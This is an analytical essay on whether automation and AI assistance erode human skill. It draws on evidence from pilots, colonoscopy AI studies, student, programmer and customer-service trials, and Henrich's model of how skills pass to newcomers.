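In 2019 the United States and three other countries asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to study dependence on automation. Their paper, *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, reported that errors in manual flying had caused or contributed to 92 per cent of accidents related to managing the flight path between 2009 and 2016. This is a good reason to care about manual flying, but it does not show that pilots have got worse at it. Showing that would require the same percentage for an earlier period and some idea of how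 often pilots make these errors on flights that land safely.

### If pilots are getting worse, why did flying get safer?

The four governments agreed that automation had made flying safer overall. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, also agreed at the hearing on the Asiana crash. He insisted there too that "the human must be the boss," according to AOPA, an American pilots' association.

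Flying can become safer even as pilots become less skilled. The risk of an accident after an automation failure depends on how often the automation leaves the crew with a problem and how often the crew fail to solve it. To use invented numbers, suppose such a problem occurs on one flight in 10,000 and the crew fail one time in 100, which gives one accident per million flights. If better automation then reduces these problems to one flight in 100,000, but crews with less practice fail five times as often, or one time in 20, the accident rate halves to one per two million flights.

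The improvement in safety is a strong argument against removing automation from aircraft, and it may justify accepting some loss of skill. But accident rates mostly reflect flights on which the automation worked, so an airline can't use them to judge whether its pilots could fly without it.

### What airlines know now

An ICAO working group later found that many pilots rely too heavily on automation and are deficient in basic hand-flying, as Massy-Beresford and Broderick reported in *ICAO Study*. The group attributed this to training and guidance that had not kept up with the technology. The problem occurred in more than one region, according to Massy-Beresford in *Automation Dependence Evident Globally, ICAO Study Suggests*. ICAO's training panel is still reviewing automation dependency and possible remedies, according to Straume (2026) in *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing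 Panel (PTLP)*.

A recent survey suggests that some airlines do not know how well their pilots fly by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a presentation by Sunjoo Advani, whose company surveyed training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both figures). About 30 per cent admitted having limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. All the European airlines said they did know, though Advani doubted some of the answers. A survey of managers at about two dozen airlines cannot establish the crisis claimed in the article's title, but it is better evidence that many airlines could not rule one out.

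Advani also reported observations of actual flying. At one airline outside Europe, 25 to 30 per cent of pilots began using a significant amount of rudder after they disconnected the autopilot on approach. Their landings were not necessarily bad, but their technique was poor. In a separate case, a senior examiner struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off. These observations suggest that seniority does not guarantee manual skill, but they come from selected cases, and nobody has reported how the same pilots flew ten years ago.

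The survey also revealed a problem with using flight data to measure manual flying skill. Airlines routinely record this data and flag unusual deviations, and some respondents said that pilots avoided flying by hand because they were afraid of being flagged. If so, monitoring meant to keep flying safe is reducing practice. The data would also be misleading, because the pilots least sure of their skills may be the ones who never switch the autopilot off.

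### Pilots who never had much practice

The pilots in the 747 study had learned to fly by hand before they came to depend on automation. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result about hand control assumed this early mastery and might no longer hold if airlines reduced basic training. Pilots who never mastered hand flying face never-skilling (not acquiring a skill) rather than deskilling (losing one), and a few practice sessions might not be enough to teach them.

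There is much less evidence about pilots with little experience. The Los Angeles Times reported that one Asiana co-pilot told investigators he had never attempted a manual landing with passengers on board. Another said he had seen a captain make fewer than five in three years. According to Halldale, one comment in the airline survey was that less experienced pilots tended to practise manual flying less than experienced ones. If this is common, the pilots who most need the practice get the least of it. But these are recollections and impressions, and no one tested the pilots concerned.

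The best measurements of younger pilots are more encouraging. The short-haul first officers in the Munich study were about 30 years old, had left flight school about six years earlier, and had flown most of their hours in the highly automated A320. Yet they flew accurately, and in the 2014 comparison they did much better than captains twenty years older. At this airline, at least, pilots who began their careers in automated aircraft had still learned to fly by hand.

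That finding is more than ten years old and comes from a single European airline with its own training scheme. It also doesn't show whether these first officers were as good as first officers of the same age were in 1980. That comparison would require test results from both groups on the same task, and none of the studies here has them.

### How to measure decay

A study of deskilling should start by testing each part of the skill separately. For pilots, that means testing hand control, scanning, navigation and diagnosis, each with the relevant automation off. A single overall score would hide the pattern that Casner and colleagues found. It also helps to record the size of every error, which gives early warning of decline, and whether the error crossed a safety limit, which shows whether the person can still do the job.

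People are poor judges of their own decline. Haslbeck and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which pilots rated their manual skills higher than their performance justified. For the same reason, researchers should test a random sample rather than volunteers, and assure participants that the results will not be used against them.

The right baseline depends on the question. A fixed standard, such as the one-dot limit, shows whether someone can work without automation today. Comparing them with colleagues who practise more gives a rough idea of how much practice helps, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Proving that someone's skill has declined requires their own earlier results, which are easiest to collect before the automation is introduced. The same applies to a hospital about to introduce AI.

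Even a before-and-after comparison can mislead, because people age and the second test may be harder. An airline could deal with this by testing pilots when they finish converting to a long-haul aircraft, and then choosing half of them at random for regular hand-flying in a simulator. A year later it would test everyone again on the same aircraft. If $E_0$ is a group's average error at the start and $E_1$ its average error a year later, the cost of ordinary practice compared with extra practice is

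$$(E_1 - E_0)_{\text{ordinary}} - (E_1 - E_0)_{\text{extra}}$$

If the error rises from 0.20 to 0.35 of a dot in the ordinary group and from 0.20 to 0.25 in the group given extra practice (invented figures), the missing practice accounts for 0.10 of the ordinary group's 0.15 rise. The remaining 0.05 has some other cause, or is a loss that the extra practice did not prevent. Both groups fly the same aircraft, so this design avoids the main weakness of the comparison between fleets.

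Pilots' response to surprise has to be tested separately, because a pilot who knows that a stall is coming is spared the hardest part, recognising it. One way to do this is to give the same fault to two randomly chosen groups and warn only one of them. If the warned pilots cannot recover, they lack the handling skill or don't know the procedure. If only the unwarned pilots fail, they are weak at noticing and diagnosing the fault, and more practice at the expected manoeuvre may not help much. The faults have to change regularly, because pilots tell their colleagues what to expect.

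Letting pilots who fail try again also helps show whether they are rusty or need retraining. A pilot who is back within limits after three approaches was only rusty. An airline might reasonably accept that if its pilots would have time to warm up, but in an emergency they would not. A pilot who still cannot fly within limits after several days of practice needs proper teaching, which is possible only while the airline still has instructors who can fly by hand.

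## Measuring what AI assistance does to experts and learners

The pilots in the simulator studies had flown automated aircraft for years before anyone tested them, so the researchers had to guess how well they would have flown without those years of automation. AI assistants are new enough that researchers can still give one to some people, withhold it from others and then test everybody without it. They have done this with schoolchildren and programmers, but studies of doctors have mostly used weaker designs.

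### The comparison that answers the question

The effect of AI on skill can be measured by comparing two groups, as in the airline design. One group works with an AI for a while, a similar group works without it, and then both do the same task unaided. The effect is the first group's average score on that task minus the second's. It can be negative even when both groups improve. If trainees improve from 40 to 50 points with the AI and from 40 to 60 without it (invented figures), the effect is minus 10. A negative effect suggests deskilling in experts and never-skilling, or at least slower learning, in learners.

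Tsipursky (2026) writes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that most commercial evaluations measure only the work people produce while using AI. That work reflects both the person's ability and the AI's. For example, a student who copies a correct solution hands in the same page as one who works it out.

Assisted work can also make people look less skilled than they are. Tsipursky describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did realistic consulting tasks. On 18 tasks that the AI could handle, the people using it did more work, and did it faster and better. On one problem that the researchers had picked because the AI would get it wrong, AI users were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer than people working alone. They had followed bad advice, so the result doesn't show that they had lost any skill.

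Following people over time also doesn't help much without a comparison group. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times in six months, with 21 to 36 people taking part each time. Participants got 95 per cent of answers right on the easiest problem and 48 per cent on the hardest. The difference in difficulty would produce a gap even without AI, so the gap does not show a decline. The researchers said they could not infer causes without a control group, which would have been difficult to find because the share of participants using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent during the study.

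### Nineteen Polish endoscopists

The most cited evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer. AI systems analyze the video during the examination and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

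In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such an AI system in late 2021. The system was then active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months or so after it, covering September 2021 to March 2022. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

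Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. That is a fall of six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is quite uncertain. The result held when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

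This is the right kind of comparison because performance was unaided in both groups of examinations. But the two groups came from different months, and a good deal else had changed.

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that tired or hurried doctors might find less for reasons unrelated to AI. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust only for what the records contained, and more than a third of patients' records lacked a reason for the examination.

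On the days with AI, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This was more than they found alone in the same months but less than they had found alone the previous autumn, though the difference from the autumn was not statistically significant. The three rates fit two explanations. The doctors may have become worse, and the AI made up only half of the loss. Or the patients or the workload may have lowered detection on every day, and the AI helped about as much as usual.

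If Budzyń and colleagues are right about the first explanation, many randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may overstate its benefit, because they compare examinations with and without AI in the same period. If working with AI makes doctors worse at working without it, they will detect less in the comparison examinations, and the AI will look more useful than it is. In Poland, such a comparison would suggest that AI raised detection by about three points, although detection with AI was about three points lower than detection before AI was introduced.

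The researchers themselves raised another possible explanation, regression to the mean. A centre that happens to do unusually well in one period will probably do less well in the next. The highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent, fell by 12 percentage points, while the counts for the centre with the lowest starting rate imply a fall of less than one point. Regression may well explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it is a less convincing explanation for the average fall, because nobody had selected these four centres for doing unusually well in the first period.

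### Lost skill or less attention

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and thought that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The pilots in the 1971 experiment did lose some of their mental skills in a similar time, after four months without any flying. But the Polish doctors were still getting plenty of practice, since they did nearly half of their examinations without AI.

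Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cited two experiments, both of which concern attention rather than ability. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, offered a kinder interpretation, which they called skill reallocation. A doctor who can leave some of the spotting to the machine may put more effort into other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the doctors' remaining unaided ability go. The idea is plausible, but the Polish data cannot support it, because nobody measured whether the doctors had become better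 at anything else. Responding to the letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

When a doctor misses a growth, the effect on the patient is the same whether the cause was lost skill or inattention, but the cause matters a great deal for the next generation of doctors. An inattentive expert can still teach, and a hospital can probably correct inattention by changing the doctors' routine. If its experts have lost the skill, the hospital needs someone else to retrain them.

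A fairly simple test would separate the two. Researchers could show the doctors recorded examinations containing known adenomas, and pay a randomly chosen half of them for each one they find. If the paid doctors return to their old standard, they had not lost the skill.

### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

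| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Three of the experienced doctors found more than they had at the start, and three found less.

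When numbers are limited, a finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a real change. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. If those are the polyps inattentive doctors miss, the problem would not appear in its results. The Polish results offer slight support for this, since doctors there found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the introduction of AI as before.

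Pedersen and colleagues suggested that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors were no longer using it by the final phase. Deskilling might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes this solution harder to accept. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, after it had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked both with and without AI during the same period. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. The study covered 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*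 (2026), nearly three times as many as the Polish study.

Pedersen and colleagues pointed out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience. Such improvement could hide a loss of skill. None of the three studies had a group of doctors who went without AI throughout. The evidence from colonoscopy therefore justifies checking doctors' unaided performance, but it does not establish that experienced doctors lose their skill.

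The same gap matters more for doctors in training. After adjusting for differences between patients, the inexperienced Norwegians' unaided detection showed almost no change, although they took part for well over a year and trainees might be expected to improve in that time. They may have already learned most of what they were going to learn, which some earlier research suggests happens after a few hundred examinations. Or they might have improved if they had not used the AI. Deciding between these explanations would require a comparison group of trainees working without AI.

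*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI raised detection while the trainees were using it. It doesn't show whether they became more competent on their own either, and it ranks that question first for future research.

### Students with a chatbot and students with a tutor

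For learners, there are randomised trials. The best known, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, involved nearly 1,000 high-school students, and Tsipursky summarises its results. One group practised mathematics in the ordinary way, a second used a chatbot that would supply answers if asked, and a third used an AI tutor that the researchers had designed to make students engage with the problem instead of giving them the solution. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

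| Group | Practice score, relative to ordinary practice | Exam score without AI, relative to ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-giving chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guiding tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These differences are relative to the ordinary group's scores. If that group had scored 30 out of 100 in both practice and the exam (an invented figure), the chatbot group would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. The tutor group would have scored about 68 in practice and about 30 in the exam.

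A school that looked only at the practice scores would have judged both tools successful and adopted them. Those scores did not show that the chatbot students had learned less than their classmates from the same practice time, though they had probably not forgotten any mathematics.

The tutor's guidance seems to have prevented the harm, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students who had no AI at all, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. Students also could not easily misuse the tutor, whereas at home a student who finds it tiresome can generally open an ordinary chatbot. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, recalls having argued that AI makes it tempting to take the easy way out, because it supplies the exact answer with little or no effort. If he is right, a tool that guides students protects their learning only as long as they keep choosing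 it over an ordinary chatbot.

### Programmers learning something new

Professional programmers can run into the same problem. In January 2026 Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reported a randomised trial with 52 software engineers who had to use an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code for a particular purpose. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz on what they had learned.

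The engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The gap of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the other group's score, so it is proportionally larger than the 17 per cent difference in the school trial. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. This weakness matters because people who let an AI write their code still have to notice when the code is wrong.

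The trial is small, and a quiz after a single task measures what people learned on first contact. Engineers who use a library for months have many more chances to learn it. But the comparison was realistic, since the group without AI had the web and the instructions, as programmers did before AI. The result is also more credible because it is awkward for a company that sells AI assistants to programmers.

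### Customer-service agents who kept what they learned

The best evidence on the other side is a study Tsipursky describes of 5,172 customer-support agents, whose firm introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the newer and less skilled agents gained most.

The researchers used unplanned outages of the assistant to test how agents performed without it. Agents who had worked with the assistant kept some of their improvement during the outages. The less experienced ones also seemed to have started communicating more like the firm's best agents.

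Outages are short, and agents may still remember the AI's recent suggestions when one begins. A randomised trial would be more convincing, but the study covers far more people than the trial with programmers, and they were doing their real jobs. Its results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that help from AI prevents learning.

Tsipursky suggests that feedback explains why the agents learned something lasting and the students with the chatbot did not. An agent edits the proposed reply, sees how the customer responds and then handles the next case, while a student who copies a solution skips the work that the exercise was for. Another possible reason is that the agents could learn by copying, because good replies can be reused. A tactful way of calming one angry customer will often work on the next, but the answer to one equation doesn't help solve another.

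Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The researchers did not vary the feedback while keeping the job the same, and teenagers learning mathematics differ from paid staff in many other ways. The school trial provides stronger evidence on the narrower question of how the tool's design matters, because it randomly assigned students to the chatbot or the tutor. If students had chosen, the keen ones might have picked the tutor and done well in the exam anyway.

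### What the wider research on schools adds

There is a lot of research on AI in schools, but little of it can show whether the school trial is typical. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, November 2026), a review published at Stanford by the AI Hub for Education, draws on a collection that held 1,686 papers at the end of June. Only 52 of them, about 3 per cent, used a design that could test cause and effect. The share is low partly because some papers on AI in schools were never meant to measure its effects. But the 52 also include studies of AI for teachers, so even fewer bear on students' unaided skill.

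In the review's earlier edition, from March, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) had only 20 such papers. They found that students did better on mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it. Tools that led students through the reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots. Many of the studies involved adults, took place outside the United States or consisted of a single session of perhaps 20 minutes.

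The 32 papers added since the March edition appeared between October 2025 and June 2026. Five studied students in American schools, which no paper in the March edition had done. The new papers have not overturned the pattern. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use always helped.

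The economist Deming has become more hopeful about AI's effect on learning after reviewing more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, for a podcast series. In January 2026 he could find only a few good studies, and they clearly showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November he had found good uses of AI as well as bad ones. His change of mind is worth taking seriously because he started as a sceptic and the new evidence is mostly experimental.

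Other summaries deserve less trust. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All of them had reached a favourable conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Pooling cannot fix problems in the underlying studies. If some of those studies tested students while they could still use AI, the average provides little evidence of what the students can do alone.

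### From a few months to a generation

Extending any of these results in a straight line would be a mistake. If the Polish doctors had kept losing six points every three months, they would have stopped finding adenomas altogether in a little over a year. Either the loss levels off or it was never a steady loss of skill, and a study that ends after three months can't show which.

With students there is more room for disagreement, because later lessons build on earlier ones. Suppose that a year of learning with an answer-giving chatbot leaves students at 95 per cent of the skill they would otherwise have had (an invented figure). If they catch up whenever they need the missing material, they might still be at 95 per cent or better after ten years. If each year's shortfall makes the next year's lessons harder by the same proportion, they end up at

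$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

or 60 per cent. A one-year trial would give the same result in both cases.

The longest exposure in this research was to an older kind of automation. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. According to Scientific American, when the system was taken away, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is unsurprising, since they had hardly done the tasks for ten years, and it makes lasting deskilling more plausible than the colonoscopy studies do. However, the study covers only one group of accountants, and they may have been able to relearn the tasks within a week.

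AI tools are also changing faster than researchers can study them. The school trial tested one generation of AI. A newer model may explain mathematics better, but it can also do more of a student's homework, so the trial could overstate or understate a newer model's effect on learning. The finding that practice scores and unaided exam scores can move in opposite directions will probably hold for longer, because it depends on who does the work rather than on how capable the model is.

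These experiments test people who used AI, but not the people they later teach. They therefore don't show whether a trainee who ends up slightly less skilled than her teacher will pass on slightly less to her own students or still pass on everything that matters.

A more informative study would start with trainees, since experts who learned before AI will eventually retire whatever happens to their skills. In colonoscopy, for example, researchers could randomly assign whole training programmes to one of three arrangements: no AI for the first two years, an AI that comments only after the trainee has committed to a judgement, or an AI that marks growths from the first day. Assigning whole programmes is better than assigning individuals because trainees in the same hospital learn from one another.

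Every six months, all the trainees would examine the same recorded cases without AI. Using recordings avoids the problem with the Polish study, because the patients cannot change between tests. It also avoids putting real patients at risk from an unaided novice. Some cases should be of an unfamiliar type, to test whether trainees have learned to search or only to recognise what the AI usually marks.

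Budzyń and colleagues proposed randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This design works better for measuring a temporary effect on attention than for measuring a lasting loss of skill. A doctor who lost skill while working with AI would still lack it in the period without AI, which would blur the comparison. Trials that assign doctors to separate groups, one with AI and one without, avoid this problem.

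The study would have to be large. For a detection rate, the standard formula for the number of examinations needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. This gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect a fall from 30 to 25 per cent, each group needs about 1,250 examinations, and more than that in practice, because examinations by the same doctor resemble one another. The inexperienced doctors in Norway did 476 in their final phase.

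At the end of training, everyone who fell short would practise without AI for a few months and retake the test. If they caught up quickly, their programmes would only have delayed the learning. Once some of the trainees had become teachers, the researchers would test those trainees' own students in the same way. This might take ten years, but it would provide the first direct evidence on whether a loss grows or fades from one generation to the next. The group that learns without AI has to start while there are still programmes willing to train doctors that way and teachers able to do it.

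## Checking whether skill still passes to newcomers

A ten-year trial would show directly whether skill loss grows from one generation to the next, but most people who have to judge this cannot wait that long. In the meantime, they can examine transmission, the passing of a skill from people who have it to their successors. Transmission can fail because too few people are learning the skill, or because those learning it have weaker teachers than before.

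### How many learners a skill needs

Most learners end up less skilled than the best person they could have learned from. A skill survives only if a few learners surpass that person, and a larger group is more likely to include such people. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) modeled this idea to estimate the minimum number of people needed to maintain a skill of a given difficulty.

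Suppose $N$ people make fishing nets, and each has a skill score. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Henrich used $\alpha$ for the gap between the best net-maker's score and the score learners most commonly reach. This gap is large when the skill is hard to pick up by watching. He used $\beta$ for the spread of the learners' scores, which is large when they make very different mistakes, including an occasional lucky one.

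Henrich assumed that scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail at the top. On this curve the average is $0.577\beta$ above the most common score, so the average learner falls short of the best net-maker by $\alpha - 0.577\beta$. The best of $N$ people is typically $\beta \ln N$ above the group's average. Each generation therefore gains $\beta \ln N$ by copying the best person instead of an average one, and loses $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ because it copies imperfectly. The change in average skill is

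$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

If $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$ for a skill, the average learner ends up $6.42\beta$ below the best practitioner. In a group of about 616 people, the best practitioner is also $6.42\beta$ above the average, so average skill stays constant. In a group of 300, the best practitioner is only $5.70\beta$ above the average, so average skill falls by $0.72\beta$ per generation, a little over half a standard deviation of the learners' scores.

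Difficulty matters much more than population size in this equation. A group needs only 83 people to keep a skill if $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, but nearly 1,700 if it is eight times $\beta$. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills first, and may keep improving at the easy ones.

Henrich hoped that experiments would one day measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for real crafts. An organisation could attempt a rough version with its own test scores. The standard deviation of a Gumbel distribution is $1.28\beta$, so the threshold works out as

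$$N^* = e^{\,1.28\,D/S}$$

where $D$ is how far trainees finish below the best expert on average, and $S$ is the standard deviation of the trainees' scores. If trainees finish 10 points behind with a standard deviation of 4 (invented figures), the skill needs about 25 people. If they start using a tool that does part of the work and then finish 15 points behind, it needs over 120. A trade with 40 practitioners would go from improving to declining without losing a single member. The answer depends heavily on how often a trainee does exceptionally well, which few trades have enough trainees to measure, so it is only good for telling dozens from thousands.

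### Tasmania and other isolated places

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal people on the Australian side of the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

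Some of the difference came from loss. People in Tasmania were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared altogether. Warm clothing probably disappeared too, because people seem to have used some of the bone tools to make it. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich's model predicts this combination of hard skills declining while easier ones improve.

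He estimated that about 800 people, out of a population of about 4,000, were learning a given craft. Before the sea rose, craftsmen had belonged to a network that extended into southern Australia. The equation shows that 800 learners would be too few to sustain a hard enough skill, but nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for making bone tools, so it can't show whether that skill was hard enough.

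Similar losses happened elsewhere. The people of the Torres Islands, in northern Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century they had only flimsy bamboo rafts that were no use for fishing. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands also stopped making canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century they had begun to relearn the skill, although their new canoes were cruder. Henrich thought this evidence too thin to support any particular model.

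The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are another well-known case. By the usual account, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, and the survivors went without kayaks, bows and fishing spears for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. Because this loss was sudden, it can be explained without Henrich's slow build-up of copying errors. It is more like a factory whose senior staff all retire in the same year. The recovery is only partly reassuring, because it depended on another group that had kept the skills.

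### What the critics dispute

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that the Tasmanians' technology may have been adequate for their surroundings, so a small toolkit would not show that copying had failed. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is also cold, wet and windy. People there hunted many of the same kinds of animals, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they had kept in touch with groups to their north. In his reply to Read, Henrich (2006) added that he had meant "skill" to include knowledge.

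Other evidence is open to dispute too. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which looks like the loss of fishing, but the archaeologist Everett Bassett suggested that the earlier bones came from seals' stomachs. Henrich replied that never taking up fishing on such a rich coast would be just as puzzling as giving it up.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues made a broader attack in 2016. They argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity, and questioned whether hunter-gatherers learn in the way the models require. In Henrich's equation everybody can identify the most skilled person and copy them, but many people learn crafts from their parents. Henrich had considered this. If people learn from the best practitioner only a fraction $p$ of the time and otherwise from their parents, his equation becomes

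$$\Delta \bar z = p\,[-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

The threshold stays the same, and skill changes more slowly. But if $p$ is close to zero, the size of the group hardly matters. The studies he cited disagree widely about this. Some attribute 70 to 80 per cent of craft learning to parents, while others found that parents explained only about 5 per cent of the differences between adults.

Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* and concluded that the environment influences hunter-gatherers' technology more than population size does. Defenders of the demographic model replied that the critics had ignored research linking population size to rates of innovation.

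This argument is mostly about the archaeological record, and people running a hospital or a foundry don't need to settle it. Modern learners have textbooks and examinations, and their mistakes get corrected, all of which reduces $\alpha$. In the late 1980s, by one insider's count, the United States had only about fifty good nuclear weapons designers, and they were still training successors in a very difficult craft. So Henrich's model gives good reason to worry more about a hard skill with few practitioners than about an easy one with many, but it can't provide a minimum staffing level.

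For a modern trade, $N$ should count only the people whose work a learner can watch and compare. A trainee who sees just two radiologists at work can copy only the better of them, even if the country has thousands.

### When novices pay with their work

A surgeon or senior lawyer can take only a few trainees, so access to the best teachers is scarce. In Ide's model, novices become as skilled as the experts they work for, so automation can slow the growth of skill by moving some novices to less skilled experts.

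Novices exchange routine work for training. A novice who trains with a top expert will earn more later, so she would pay for the place if she could. But she has no savings, and she cannot borrow because a lender cannot inspect or repossess her knowledge. She can only accept a low wage, and wages cannot fall below zero. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places even when they pay nothing. Ide interprets "nothing" loosely, to include jobs with very long hours, such as those of junior bankers and hospital residents.

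Novices do routine work for an expert in exchange for training. When a machine takes over some of that work, the expert saves money or produces more, and has no reason to consider the income a displaced novice would have earned decades later. So the expert takes on fewer novices, and the rest learn from someone less skilled.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose each expert's project consists of five routine tasks, and machines are 1.5 times as productive as novices at a task. Suppose also that expert skill follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 4, so the share of experts at least $x$ times as skilled as the weakest is $x^{-4}$. One expert in sixteen is then at least twice as skilled as the weakest.

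At first, machines do one task and each producing expert hires four novices, so the top quarter of experts train everybody. The weakest expert in that quarter is about 1.41 ($4^{1/4}$) times as skilled as the weakest expert overall, and her novices will be the weakest experts of the next generation. Skill therefore rises by 41 per cent per generation across the whole distribution. If machines then take over a second task, each expert hires three novices, the top third of experts train everybody, and growth falls to about 32 per cent ($3^{1/4} - 1$).

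Output nevertheless rises immediately, for two reasons. The machine is better at the second task than the novice was, which raises the output of each project by 50 per cent. The displaced novices also allow a third more experts to produce, although these experts are on average 7 per cent less skilled than the smaller group was. After $k$ generations, output compared with what it would have been without the change is

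$$1.5 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{-0.75} \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{0.25k}$$

| Generations after the change | Output compared with the old path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86% higher |
| 4 | 40% higher |
| 8 | 5% higher |
| 9 | 3% lower |
| 12 | 21% lower |

These figures are for gross output, which does not subtract the cost of the machines. That cost rises considerably, because there are a third more experts and each uses two machines instead of one, so the net gain is smaller than 86 per cent. If a generation of workers lasts twenty years, output falls below the old path only after about 180 years, which is too long to expect the technology to stay the same. The slowdown in growth, from roughly 1.7 to 1.4 per cent a year, is the more useful result because it starts immediately.

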